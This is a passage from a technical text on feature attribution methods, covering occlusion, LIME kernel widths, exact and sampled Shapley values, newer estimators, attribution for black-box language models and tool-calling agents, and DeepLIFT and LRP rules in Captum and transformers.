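In this section, removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value of zero. Other removal rules draw the replacement from real data, and a later section compares them. Below, $v(S)$ is the score when the input keeps only the features in the set $S$, and $N$ is the set of all $d$ features.

The methods combine these scores differently. Occlusion gives (0, 0), and the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2). LIME can give either answer or anything in between, depending on one setting.

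### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls:

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

1. Run the model on the complete input.
2. Remove feature $i$, leave the others in place, and run the model again.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.
4. Put the feature back and repeat with the next one.

Occlusion takes $d + 1$ forward passes. In the running example, the attribution is (0, 0). Occlusion fails under saturation, as saliency does, because either feature alone is enough to saturate the output.

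The same thing happens with a film review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", if either word alone is enough for the classifier to rate the review positive with high confidence.

As with gradients, you can add up the attributions and compare the total with $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Here the total is 0, but the score changes by 1. In the earlier example $x_1 x_2$, where the output needs both features, the total was 2. A total that is much too small suggests that some features can substitute for each other, and one that is much too large suggests that the output needs some features together. Occlusion is still the right method for finding out how the prediction would change if one particular feature were missing.

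### LIME

LIME removes many features at once, in random combinations, and fits a linear model to the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(h(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z$ is a mask, $h(z)$ is the masked input, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for inputs closer to the original. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. In the 2016 paper it is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ features, so it limits the length of the explanation.

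1. Choose the units that the explanation will mention. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds.
2. Draw a random mask. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw how many units to keep and then which ones.
3. Turn the mask into a real input by deleting the removed words or painting the removed superpixels grey.
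4. Run the model on this input and record the target score.
5. Compute the weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the masked and the original input and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are enough samples.
7. Select $K$ units with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Then refit those $K$ by weighted least squares. Their coefficients are the attribution.

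With only two features, one can use all four masks instead of sampling. If the masks have equal weights, the coefficient of $x_1$ is the average score with $x_1$ minus the average score without it, which is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. The coefficient of $x_2$ is also $\tfrac12$, and the intercept is $\tfrac14$.

| Mask | Model's score | LIME's fit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 |
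| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |

The linear fit predicts 1.25 for the input it is meant to explain, where the model gives 1. Nothing in the procedure forces the two to match. The two coefficients happen to add up to 1, the change in the score, but with three features that can each saturate the output alone, the same calculation gives each feature 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

The limit $K$ can also make an explanation misleading. With $K = 1$, LIME has to drop one of the two features, although they are equally important. The remaining feature keeps its coefficient of 1/2, and the reader cannot tell that the other would have been an equally good choice.

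Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the result to the user. In the equal-weight fit above, the linear model explains two thirds of the variance in the scores. A poor fit means the model being explained is too nonlinear in this region for any list of coefficients to describe it well.

In 2016, a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees. For Inception, Google's image classifier, each explanation took around 10 minutes. Hardware has changed a lot since, but the running time is still the number of samples times the time for one forward pass, and it doesn't depend on the size of the training data.

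Some model behaviour cannot be detected however many samples are used. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is a property of the whole picture, so removing patches cannot reveal that the model relies on it. The units in step 1 have to include whatever the model might be using.

### Kernel width

The kernel width $\sigma$ decides how quickly the weights fall as one removes more features. Suppose that $D^2$ is the number of removed features, and let $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. In the running example, the complete input then has weight 1, the two inputs with one feature removed have weight $q$, and the fully masked input has weight $q^2$. Solving the weighted regression gives both features the coefficient

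$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

| $\sigma$ | Weight with one feature removed | Weight with both removed | Each coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Three of the four inputs score 1, so only the fully masked input shows that the features matter. As its weight falls to zero, the coefficients do too. The fit then depends only on the complete input and the inputs with a single feature removed, which makes LIME equivalent to occlusion. This equivalence holds for any number of features, as long as the regression has no penalty term.

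A narrow kernel shows what happens when the input loses a single feature, while a wide kernel averages over inputs that have lost many.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace much of LIME's instability to kernels that are too narrow. They give 0.25 as the default width for images. With that width and an image of 20 superpixels, a sample missing half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and even a sample missing only one has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. If each superpixel has an even chance of removal, only about 2 in 100,000 samples keep at least 19 of the 20.

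The samples therefore have almost no influence on the fit. The version of LIME that Tan and colleagues analyse adds a ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero, and at this width the penalty outweighs them. On one image, two runs that differed only in the random seed produced explanations with a Jaccard similarity below 0.4 (1 means identical), even with 16,384 samples each.

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to build LIME's weights into the sampling. They keep each superpixel with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weight all samples equally. They prove that this converges to the same answer as LIME and needs far fewer samples. It does not help if the kernel is much too narrow. With 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25, only about one sample in 440,000 would remove any superpixels.

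The effect of a width also depends on the distance measure. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text. The cosine distance between the mask of the original and the mask of a sample that lacks half of the 20 units is 0.29, so at the same width of 0.25 the sample's weight is about 0.25 instead of $10^{-70}$. Anyone who reports a LIME explanation should state both the width and the distance measure, and should check whether the ranking holds for a few other widths and random seeds.

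LIME either leaves each superpixel untouched or removes it entirely, so its samples are not small variations of the image, despite the "local" in its name. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that the samples' typical distance from the original was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. They propose versions of LIME that add small random changes instead, and a later section covers how such versions relate to gradients.

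### Exact Shapley values

Occlusion removes each feature from the complete input, which gives (0, 0) in the running example. Adding each feature to the empty input instead gives (1, 1), because each feature alone raises the score from 0 to 1. Occlusion therefore assigns too little total credit, and adding features to the empty input assigns too much. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over these two cases and, when there are more features, over all the cases in between.

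Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure. Put the features in random order, add them one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
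| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Many orders put the same features ahead of feature $i$, so one can group them by the set $S$ that comes first:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. To compute the values exactly:

1. Run the model on all $2^d$ masked inputs and store the scores.
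2. For each feature and each set $S$ without it, look up $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S)$ and subtract.
3. Multiply each difference by its fraction and add up the products.

Step 1 is difficult because the number of forward passes grows so quickly. Ten features need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) could still run all 65,536 masks per image for images of 16 patches in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. With more features than that, one has to estimate the values unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

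### Why this average and no other

An average over orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only rule with certain properties. Lundberg and Lee use three:

- Local accuracy means that the attributions and the intercept add up to the model's prediction. LIME's fit of 1.25 fails this.
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency concerns two models. If a feature adds at least as much to the score in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be smaller in the second.

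The older characterisation of the Shapley value, which Fumagalli and colleagues cite, uses efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency is completeness for the function $v$. Symmetry gives equal credit to features that are interchangeable, and dummy gives zero to a feature that never changes the score. Linearity means that when two score functions are added, their attributions add too.

It is easier to see from these four why there is only one solution. One can write any $v$ as a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount if all members of some group are present and nothing otherwise. The running example is

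$$v = [x_1 \text{ present}] + [x_2 \text{ present}] - [\text{both present}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Within a simple game there is no choice. Features outside the group get nothing by the dummy property, and the members have to share the payment equally by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity then allows one to add up the games. Feature $x_1$ gets 1 from the first game, 0 from the second and −1/2 from the third, for a total of 1/2.

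This argument takes $v$ as given, but the user has to construct it from the model by choosing a removal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have done this in many ways that give very different attributions, and conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless. That conclusion is too strong if the user has good reasons for a particular removal rule, but those reasons have to come from outside the theorem.

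The averaging also loses information. Suppose each feature alone raised the score to $c$ instead of 1. Then $x_1$ gets $c$ in one order and $1 - c$ in the other, so its average is 1/2 whatever $c$ is. A model that needs only one of the two features ($c = 1$) therefore has the same Shapley values as a model that needs both ($c = 0$). Occlusion distinguishes them, giving (0, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. It takes only one forward pass per feature, so it is useful to run alongside Shapley values.

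### Permutation sampling

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to use some of the orders instead of all of them:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature removed and record the score.
3. Add the features in that order, running the model after each, and credit each feature with the change.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Each ordering of the $d$ features takes about $d$ forward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that for a 100 by 100 pixel image, with each pixel as a feature, even one ordering takes 10,000 forward passes, far more than integrated gradients needs.

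The credits from one order always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, because each step begins where the last one ended. Completeness therefore holds however many orders are sampled, even one, so it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. In the running example, a single order gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both are complete.

The spread of the credits is a better guide to how many random orders to sample. Here each credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error after 100 random orders is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, and halving it takes 400 orders in total.

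Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate and takes little extra compute. A feature that comes early in one order comes late in the other, which balances the credit it gets from early and late positions. In the running example, one such pair is enough to give (1/2, 1/2).

### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each forward pass for only one or two features. KernelSHAP uses each one for all features at once, by fitting a linear model to masked inputs as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the coefficients of that linear model equal to the Shapley values, and found

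$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. LIME's weights are highest near the complete input. These are symmetric, and highest near both the complete and the empty input. With 20 features, a mask that keeps 1 or 19 of them has a weight of 0.05, while a mask that keeps 10 has a weight of about one in a million.

For the empty and the complete mask the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the linear model has to match these two scores exactly. That amounts to two constraints:

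$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the empty and the complete input.
2. Draw random masks from the rest, with probabilities proportional to the kernel.
3. Run the model on each masked input.
4. Use the two constraints to eliminate the intercept and one coefficient.
5. Fit the remaining coefficients by least squares, and recover the last one from the second constraint.

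In the running example, the constraints are $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. The two masks that keep one feature each have the weight $1/(2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1) = \tfrac12$ and the score 1, so one minimises

$$\tfrac12(1 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - \phi_2)^2$$

Replacing $\phi_2$ with $1 - \phi_1$ turns this into $\tfrac12(1 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12\phi_1^2$. The minimum is at $\phi_1 = \tfrac12$, so both features get 1/2, and the linear model now predicts exactly 1 for the complete input. It predicts 1/2 for each of the other two masks, where the model gives 1, so the constraints have only moved the error away from the complete input.

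Some implementations use a very large weight in place of the infinite one. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that this is numerically unstable and solve the constrained problem exactly, as in step 4. Either way, the second constraint forces the attributions to add up to the right total, so checking completeness doesn't test whether KernelSHAP's individual attributions are accurate. Rerunning the estimate with a new seed and comparing the individual attributions shows whether there are enough samples.

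### Paired sampling

KernelSHAP also improves if one follows each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removed. Practitioners did this for years because it worked. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. One can split any score function into an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \tfrac12\big[v(S) + v(N \setminus S)\big]$$

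The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the running example, the two masks that keep one feature are complements, and their common score $c$ belongs to the even part, so it had no effect on the result. Pairing each mask with its complement separates the two parts, so the even part doesn't act as noise in the regression as it does with unpaired masks.

*PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes every pairwise interaction between features. Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact if the model has no interactions among three or more features and there are enough samples to determine that regression.

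Pairing each mask with its complement does not always help. *Adalina* (2026) shows that, for a related estimator, pairing reduces error only if the product of a mask's score and its complement's score is positive on average, and can increase error otherwise. Fumagalli and colleagues do not guarantee that pairing improves their regressions, because it halves the number of independent samples, but the paired version was more accurate on every dataset they tried.

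Pairing works for both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. *Shapley Values* (2025) found that, for the same number of samples, paired permutation sampling had a clearly smaller error than paired KernelSHAP. But with $q$ features, each paired permutation sample takes $2q$ model runs, while each paired KernelSHAP sample takes 2. KernelSHAP is the better choice if running the model takes most of the time.

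### Which estimator to use now

The estimators of 2025 and 2026 fit something more flexible than a linear model. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a set of decision trees $t$ to the sampled scores and compute the trees' Shapley values, which is fast. They then correct for whatever the trees got wrong:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(t) + \phi_i(v - t)$$

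The second term still needs random sampling, but if the trees fit well, the remaining differences are small and so is the sampling error. Witter and colleagues call the method Regression MSR. Across eight datasets, its error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. With few samples, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, also fits trees to the scores, but only to find which interactions matter. It then runs a paired regression like KernelSHAP's and adds these interactions as extra terms, except those that affect only the even part. They compared it with other estimators at about 100 model runs per feature. The table shows the mean squared error for three of their eight test cases, scaled so that permutation sampling's error is 1. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP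 with better sampling probabilities.

| Estimator | Image classifier, 16 features | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Regression MSR | 0.08 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| OddSHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

LeverageSHAP's advantage is about the same everywhere. Regression MSR is the best of the four on images and the worst on the cancer data. OddSHAP has the best average rank over all eight cases. However, below about 10 runs per feature, it has too few samples for its regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, which are not guaranteed to approach the right answer as the budget grows.

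All of these methods choose their masks without using the scores from earlier runs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those scores to choose each new pair of masks. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and then runs the model being explained on the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Pooled over 14 test cases, this method had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it needed up to about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

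However, choosing the masks added about a minute at 2,048 model runs and about 15 minutes at 8,192 in the larger test cases. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG is worth the extra time if one run of the model takes at least a tenth of a second. If a run takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. On some problems with at most 20 features, other estimators were more accurate than ShapleyOG, and it is not yet clear why.

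Witter is an author of all three papers, and each paper ranks its own new method first, so a comparison by another group would be useful. The pattern is still plausible. With up to about 15 features and a fast model, it makes sense to compute the values exactly. With more features and at least 100 model runs per feature, OddSHAP is a good default for fast models and ShapleyOG for slow ones. With far fewer runs, a paired LeverageSHAP or KernelSHAP is simpler and about as good. The shapiq library contains all of these except ShapleyOG, whose code Rundel and colleagues have promised to publish.

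### Presence and amount

In the running example, even a perfect estimate of the Shapley values would be (1/2, 1/2), while integrated gradients give (2/3, 1/3). Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, explain the difference using a rectangle with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. The Shapley value averages the two routes along the edges, where one feature changes completely before the other starts. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal, where both features change together.

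The Shapley value therefore uses the score only at the four corners, where each feature is either fully present or absent. If the input were (20, 1) instead of (2, 1), the scores at the corners would still be 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the Shapley values would still be (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients would change to (20/21, 1/21), because $x_1$ would provide nearly all of the sum when the output stops rising. Changing a feature's amount can change the Shapley values only by changing the scores at the corners. With the input (2, 0.4), the second feature alone no longer saturates the output, so the Shapley values become (0.8, 0.2).

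Proportionality is one of two properties that Sundararajan and Najmi list. It requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, as in the running example. Integrated gradients satisfy this property, but the Shapley value does not. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two payments towards the same bill, a split of 2 to 1 seems fair, and an even split seems odd.

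The other property, demand monotonicity, favours the Shapley value. It requires that if raising a feature can never lower the score, raising it should not lower its attribution either. Integrated gradients can violate this. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where integrated gradients give (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2).

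Suppose $x_1$ is a factory's stock of engines, $x_2$ is its stock of car bodies, and the output is the number of cars it can build. With one engine and three bodies, it can build one car. The attribution (1, 0) identifies the engines as the bottleneck, while (1/2, 1/2) reflects that a car needs both.

If the factory has three bodies and the number of engines rises from two to four, output goes up from two cars to three. The Shapley value of the engines rises from 1 to 1.5, but their integrated gradient falls from 2 to 0, because the bodies have become the bottleneck and the method gives them all the credit. That result makes sense if you are looking for the bottleneck, but it is strange if you have just bought two more engines and want to know what engines contribute.

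Feng and colleagues show that Shapley values and integrated gradients agree for models that add up separate functions of each feature, and for products of different features such as $x_1 x_2 x_3$. Such a product is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, so its values at the corners determine its values in between. The methods disagree when a feature in the product is squared. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1), the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) and the integrated gradients are (1/3, 2/3).

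Feng and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on data simulated from two formulas, one purely additive and one with interactions, and compared the two methods on 100 inputs each. They judged the differences modest in both cases. They recommend the Shapley value for tabular data because many models for such data are tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients.

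## What the model must supply: outputs, gradients, activations and computing time

A user can rule out many attribution methods by checking what the model exposes. The table lists the levels of access from least to most, except for TreeSHAP, which comes last because it needs a different kind of access.

| What the user can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and read a score | Occlusion, LIME, permutation sampling, KernelSHAP |
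| Also run a backward pass | Saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients |
| Also read hidden activations and change the backward rules | DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP, relevance propagation |
| Read the split points and leaf values of decision trees | TreeSHAP |

### When the model returns only a label

LIME and sampled Shapley values need a number for each input, but some services return only a label, such as "approve" or "reject". The user can still create a target score by assigning 1 when the label matches the original input's label and 0 when it doesn't.

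Attributions computed from the label alone miss every effect that doesn't cross the decision threshold. Suppose a credit model computes $0.6a + 0.3b$ from two features that are each 0 or 1, and approves any score above 0.5. For an applicant with both features, the attributions of the score are (0.6, 0.3). The label depends only on $a$, so its attributions are (1, 0), and $b$ appears irrelevant. With many features the loss is usually smaller, because each feature changes the label for some masks and not for others, so averaging over masks gives a graded number.

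If the model's answers are random, as a language model's usually are, one can estimate the target score by submitting the same input $n$ times and taking the share of answers with the original label. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true share. With 100 samples and $p = 0.5$, it is 0.05, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.07. Effects of a few percentage points are therefore hard to distinguish from sampling noise, even though 100 masks already take 10,000 calls. Repeating calls to a deterministic classifier adds no information because it returns the same label every time.

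### When the model returns generated text

For a language model, the best target score is usually the log-probability of the response the model gave. The user keeps this response fixed, changes the prompt, and measures how probable the response is now. Miglani, Yang and colleagues compute this score in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) by adding the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, which are words or word pieces.

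Suppose a two-token response has probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 under the full prompt. Their natural logarithms add up to −1.61. If the user deletes one sentence from the prompt, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.05, and the sum falls to −3.69. Occlusion scores the sentence by the difference, 2.08, which means the response is eight times as likely with the sentence as without it. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) divides the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens, so that long and short responses are comparable.

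This requires a service that can score a given response under a changed prompt. A service that reports log-probabilities only for text it has just generated cannot do this. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* points out that reporting only the few most probable tokens is also not enough. Removing an important sentence can make the original response so improbable that its tokens drop off the list, so their log-probabilities are missing where the effect is largest. Where next-token probabilities are available, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to compute a score for each prompt token from them alone.

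If the service returns only text, the user can compare the new response with the original and use their similarity as the target score. The similarity measures in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* include BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two texts by their embeddings, and the probability a separate model assigns to one text implying the other.

A similarity score shows how much the response changed, but not in which direction. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words, and a similarity measure may rate them as close. A response can also keep its meaning when its wording changes completely. The attribution depends on the model that measures the similarity, so it partly reflects that second model. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ, so it helps to measure their similarity first, because effects smaller than this normal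 variation can't be distinguished from it.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text. The uniqueness theorem still applies, but here the user must choose a similarity measure as well as a removal rule, and different measures can give different rankings.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid querying the model for each explanation. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a network to give a low number, called an energy, to prompts and responses that belong together. Training contrasts real pairs with mismatched ones, including partial prompts and partial responses. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen output sentence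 and leave out those that fit badly.

After training, an explanation takes one run of the second network and no calls to the language model, but every target model requires new data collection and training. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal attribution. A prompt sentence can fit an output sentence well because they share a topic, even if the model would have written the same thing without it. Deleting the prompt sentence and running the model again directly tests whether it affected the output.

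### Systems that call tools

Query access also suffices for a language model that calls search engines, calculators or other tools. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, treats the tools as the features. To remove a tool, one runs the system without it. The target score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the new response and that of the response with all tools available, and a tool's attribution is its Shapley value. (Horovicz groups LIME with integrated gradients as methods that require model access, but LIME needs only scores.)

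With eight tools, AgentSHAP ran GPT-4o-mini about 130 times per prompt, while exact Shapley values require 256 runs. In a test that added four irrelevant tools to three useful ones, the expected tool had a mean attribution of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.

Horovicz also reports that removing the top-ranked tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, while removing the bottom-ranked one lowered it by 0.05. This is weak evidence that the attributions are correct, because AgentSHAP computes them from the same single-tool removals and the same similarity score. Another problem is that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of tools, because AgentSHAP samples a fixed fraction of all subsets. With 20 tools and the same sampling fraction of one half, it would need about 524,000 runs. Permutation sampling or KernelSHAP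 with a fixed budget per tool avoids this growth.

Like other Shapley values, AgentSHAP's attributions do not show which combinations of tools matter, and they also do not account for the order of the calls. Anyone who runs such a test should also replace tools that act on the world with harmless copies. One of the tools in Horovicz's experiments books hotels, so 130 runs with the real tool could make 130 bookings.

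### Gradients without reading activations

Saliency and integrated gradients need a backward pass. Backpropagation uses hidden activations, but the user doesn't need to be able to read them because the software handles them internally. In the running example, the software records whether the ReLU is on or off during the forward pass, then uses that record in the backward pass. The user supplies an input, names a target score and receives the gradient at the input.

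A program that returned only scores and gradients would therefore be enough for integrated gradients, but not for DeepLIFT.

Some software for running trained models supports only forward passes, so having the model on one's own computer doesn't guarantee access to gradients. A quick way to check a gradient is to compute it, change one feature slightly, and see whether the score changes by about that feature's gradient times the size of the change. Repeating this for several features also shows whether some part of the model blocks the gradient.

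For text, Captum takes the gradient with respect to each token's embedding and combines its components into one attribution per token, as Miglani and colleagues describe.

### Trees and pipelines with non-differentiable steps

A decision tree that returns 0.8 if income is above 50,000 and 0.3 otherwise has a slope of zero at every income except 50,000. A random forest or a boosted ensemble adds up many trees, so its output has more jumps but is still flat between them. Saliency therefore fails on tree models for the same reason as integrated gradients and gives zero to every feature of every applicant.

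A neural network can have the same problem if a non-differentiable step comes before it. Suppose a program rounds income to the nearest thousand and passes it to a network with several other features. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so income gets a gradient of zero, while the other features get ordinary gradients. The attribution looks normal, but income wrongly appears not to matter. The completeness check for integrated gradients can reveal the missing amount, but saliency has no such check.

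Selection steps are harder to notice. A question-answering system might search a database, pick the five best documents, and give them to a language model. The gradient shows how the answer depends on the text of these five documents, but not why the search picked them, because a tiny change to the question usually leaves the selection unchanged. If the search runs in a separate program, the gradient with respect to the question does not include the search.

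A gradient taken at the first differentiable step explains only what happens from there, which is enough if the user wants to know how the model used the documents. Finding out how the original question affected the answer requires perturbing the question and rerunning the whole system.

### DeepLIFT needs a rule for every non-linear operation

For linear operations, DeepLIFT can use the ordinary gradient. Every non-linear operation needs its own rule, so the software has to recognise each one. Captum, an open-source attribution library for the PyTorch framework, keeps a list. Captum's source code has rules for these standard building blocks:

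- the activation functions ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus
- max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region
- softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1

The code also handles some operations that a programmer writes directly, including exponentials, squares, inverse square roots, products, divisions, maxima and matrix products. Older versions handled only the building blocks, so support for these operations depends on the installed version.

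When an operation is on neither list, Captum uses the ordinary gradient without warning. Both lists omit SiLU, an activation function in many language models, and PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation. If a programmer writes SiLU as $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, however, Captum has rules for both parts, so it can treat two mathematically identical models differently.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows what a missing rule does. tangermeme is a toolkit for DNA models, and the example is a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. The network has two outputs. For the first, the attributions add up to the change in the score with an error of about 0.0000001. The second output requires an extra step that multiplies each score by its softmax weight, and the software has no rule for it. Over 20 baselines, the error was between 0.66 and 1.40.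 Once the user registers the step as non-linear, the error falls back to about 0.0000001.

The completeness check is the best way to find missing rules, but for DNA, users have to run it before correcting the multipliers. This correction, which is usually applied to DNA, accounts for the fact that each position holds exactly one of four letters. Captum computes its error after the correction, and in the tangermeme example it reported errors between 2.3 and 3.8 for correct attributions.

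Captum stops with an error if a network uses the same activation-function object in two places, because it can store only one set of activations for each object. Using a separate object in each place fixes this. Captum also cannot access the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent networks, so users have to rebuild these networks from simpler parts.

The choice of library also determines which DeepLIFT rules are available. Only the original DeepLIFT software supports the RevealCancel rule, according to the software's page, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*. The laboratory tested the software with TensorFlow 1.14, released in 2019.

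| Software | Rules | Products of two activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepLIFT | Rescale and RevealCancel | Not among the supported layers |
| DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues | Rescale | Ordinary gradient, so the total can be wrong |
| DeepExplainer, in the SHAP library | Rescale | Splits the joint effect, so the total is right |
| Captum | Rescale | Splits the joint effect, so the total is right |

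SHAP's DeepExplainer checks the total of the attributions by default. Users sometimes switch the check off when it fails, which leaves them with attributions that may be wrong because of a missing rule.

### Why attention and normalisation are hard

Current language models are transformers, and two of their standard parts cause trouble for backward methods. In attention, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted sum:

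$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, and the weight $a_j$ determines how much of it to use. Both depend on the input. If a single term has $a = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, the output is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to $a$ and 2 to $v$, for a total of 4.

Normalisation divides a list of activations by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all of them has no effect on the output. As a result, gradient times input always adds up to zero across such a layer. A simple version divides by the length of the list:

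$$y_1 = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

For $x = (3, 4)$, the output is 0.6. Gradient times input gives 0.384 to $x_1$ and −0.384 to $x_2$. The attribution to $x_2$ is negative because raising $x_2$ increases the divisor and lowers the output. The two attributions sum to zero, so they don't account for the output of 0.6.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses rules to pass the target score backward through the network, without a baseline. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The shares in each layer should add up to the target score, although *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) notes that constants in the network absorb part of it.

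*XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants. In the attention example, the value gets the full 2 and the weight gets 0. In the normalisation example, $x_1$ gets 0.6 and $x_2$ gets 0. The totals are now right, but the attribution no longer shows that $x_2$ lowers the output. Similarly, a word that only directs attention to another word gets no attribution.

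AttnLRP instead splits the credit for a product in half, so the weight and the value each get 1. The weight's share then continues backward through the softmax that produced it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the softmax rule from gradient times input, and it amounts to

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a raw attention score, $s_i$ is the weight that the softmax makes of it, $R'_i$ is the credit that arrives at this weight, and $R_i$ is the credit passed on.

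Much of the credit can be lost at the softmax. For example, raw scores of 1.1 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight receives a credit of 1, only about 0.27 reaches the first raw score and none reaches the second. The rest goes to the constant term in the softmax's linear approximation.

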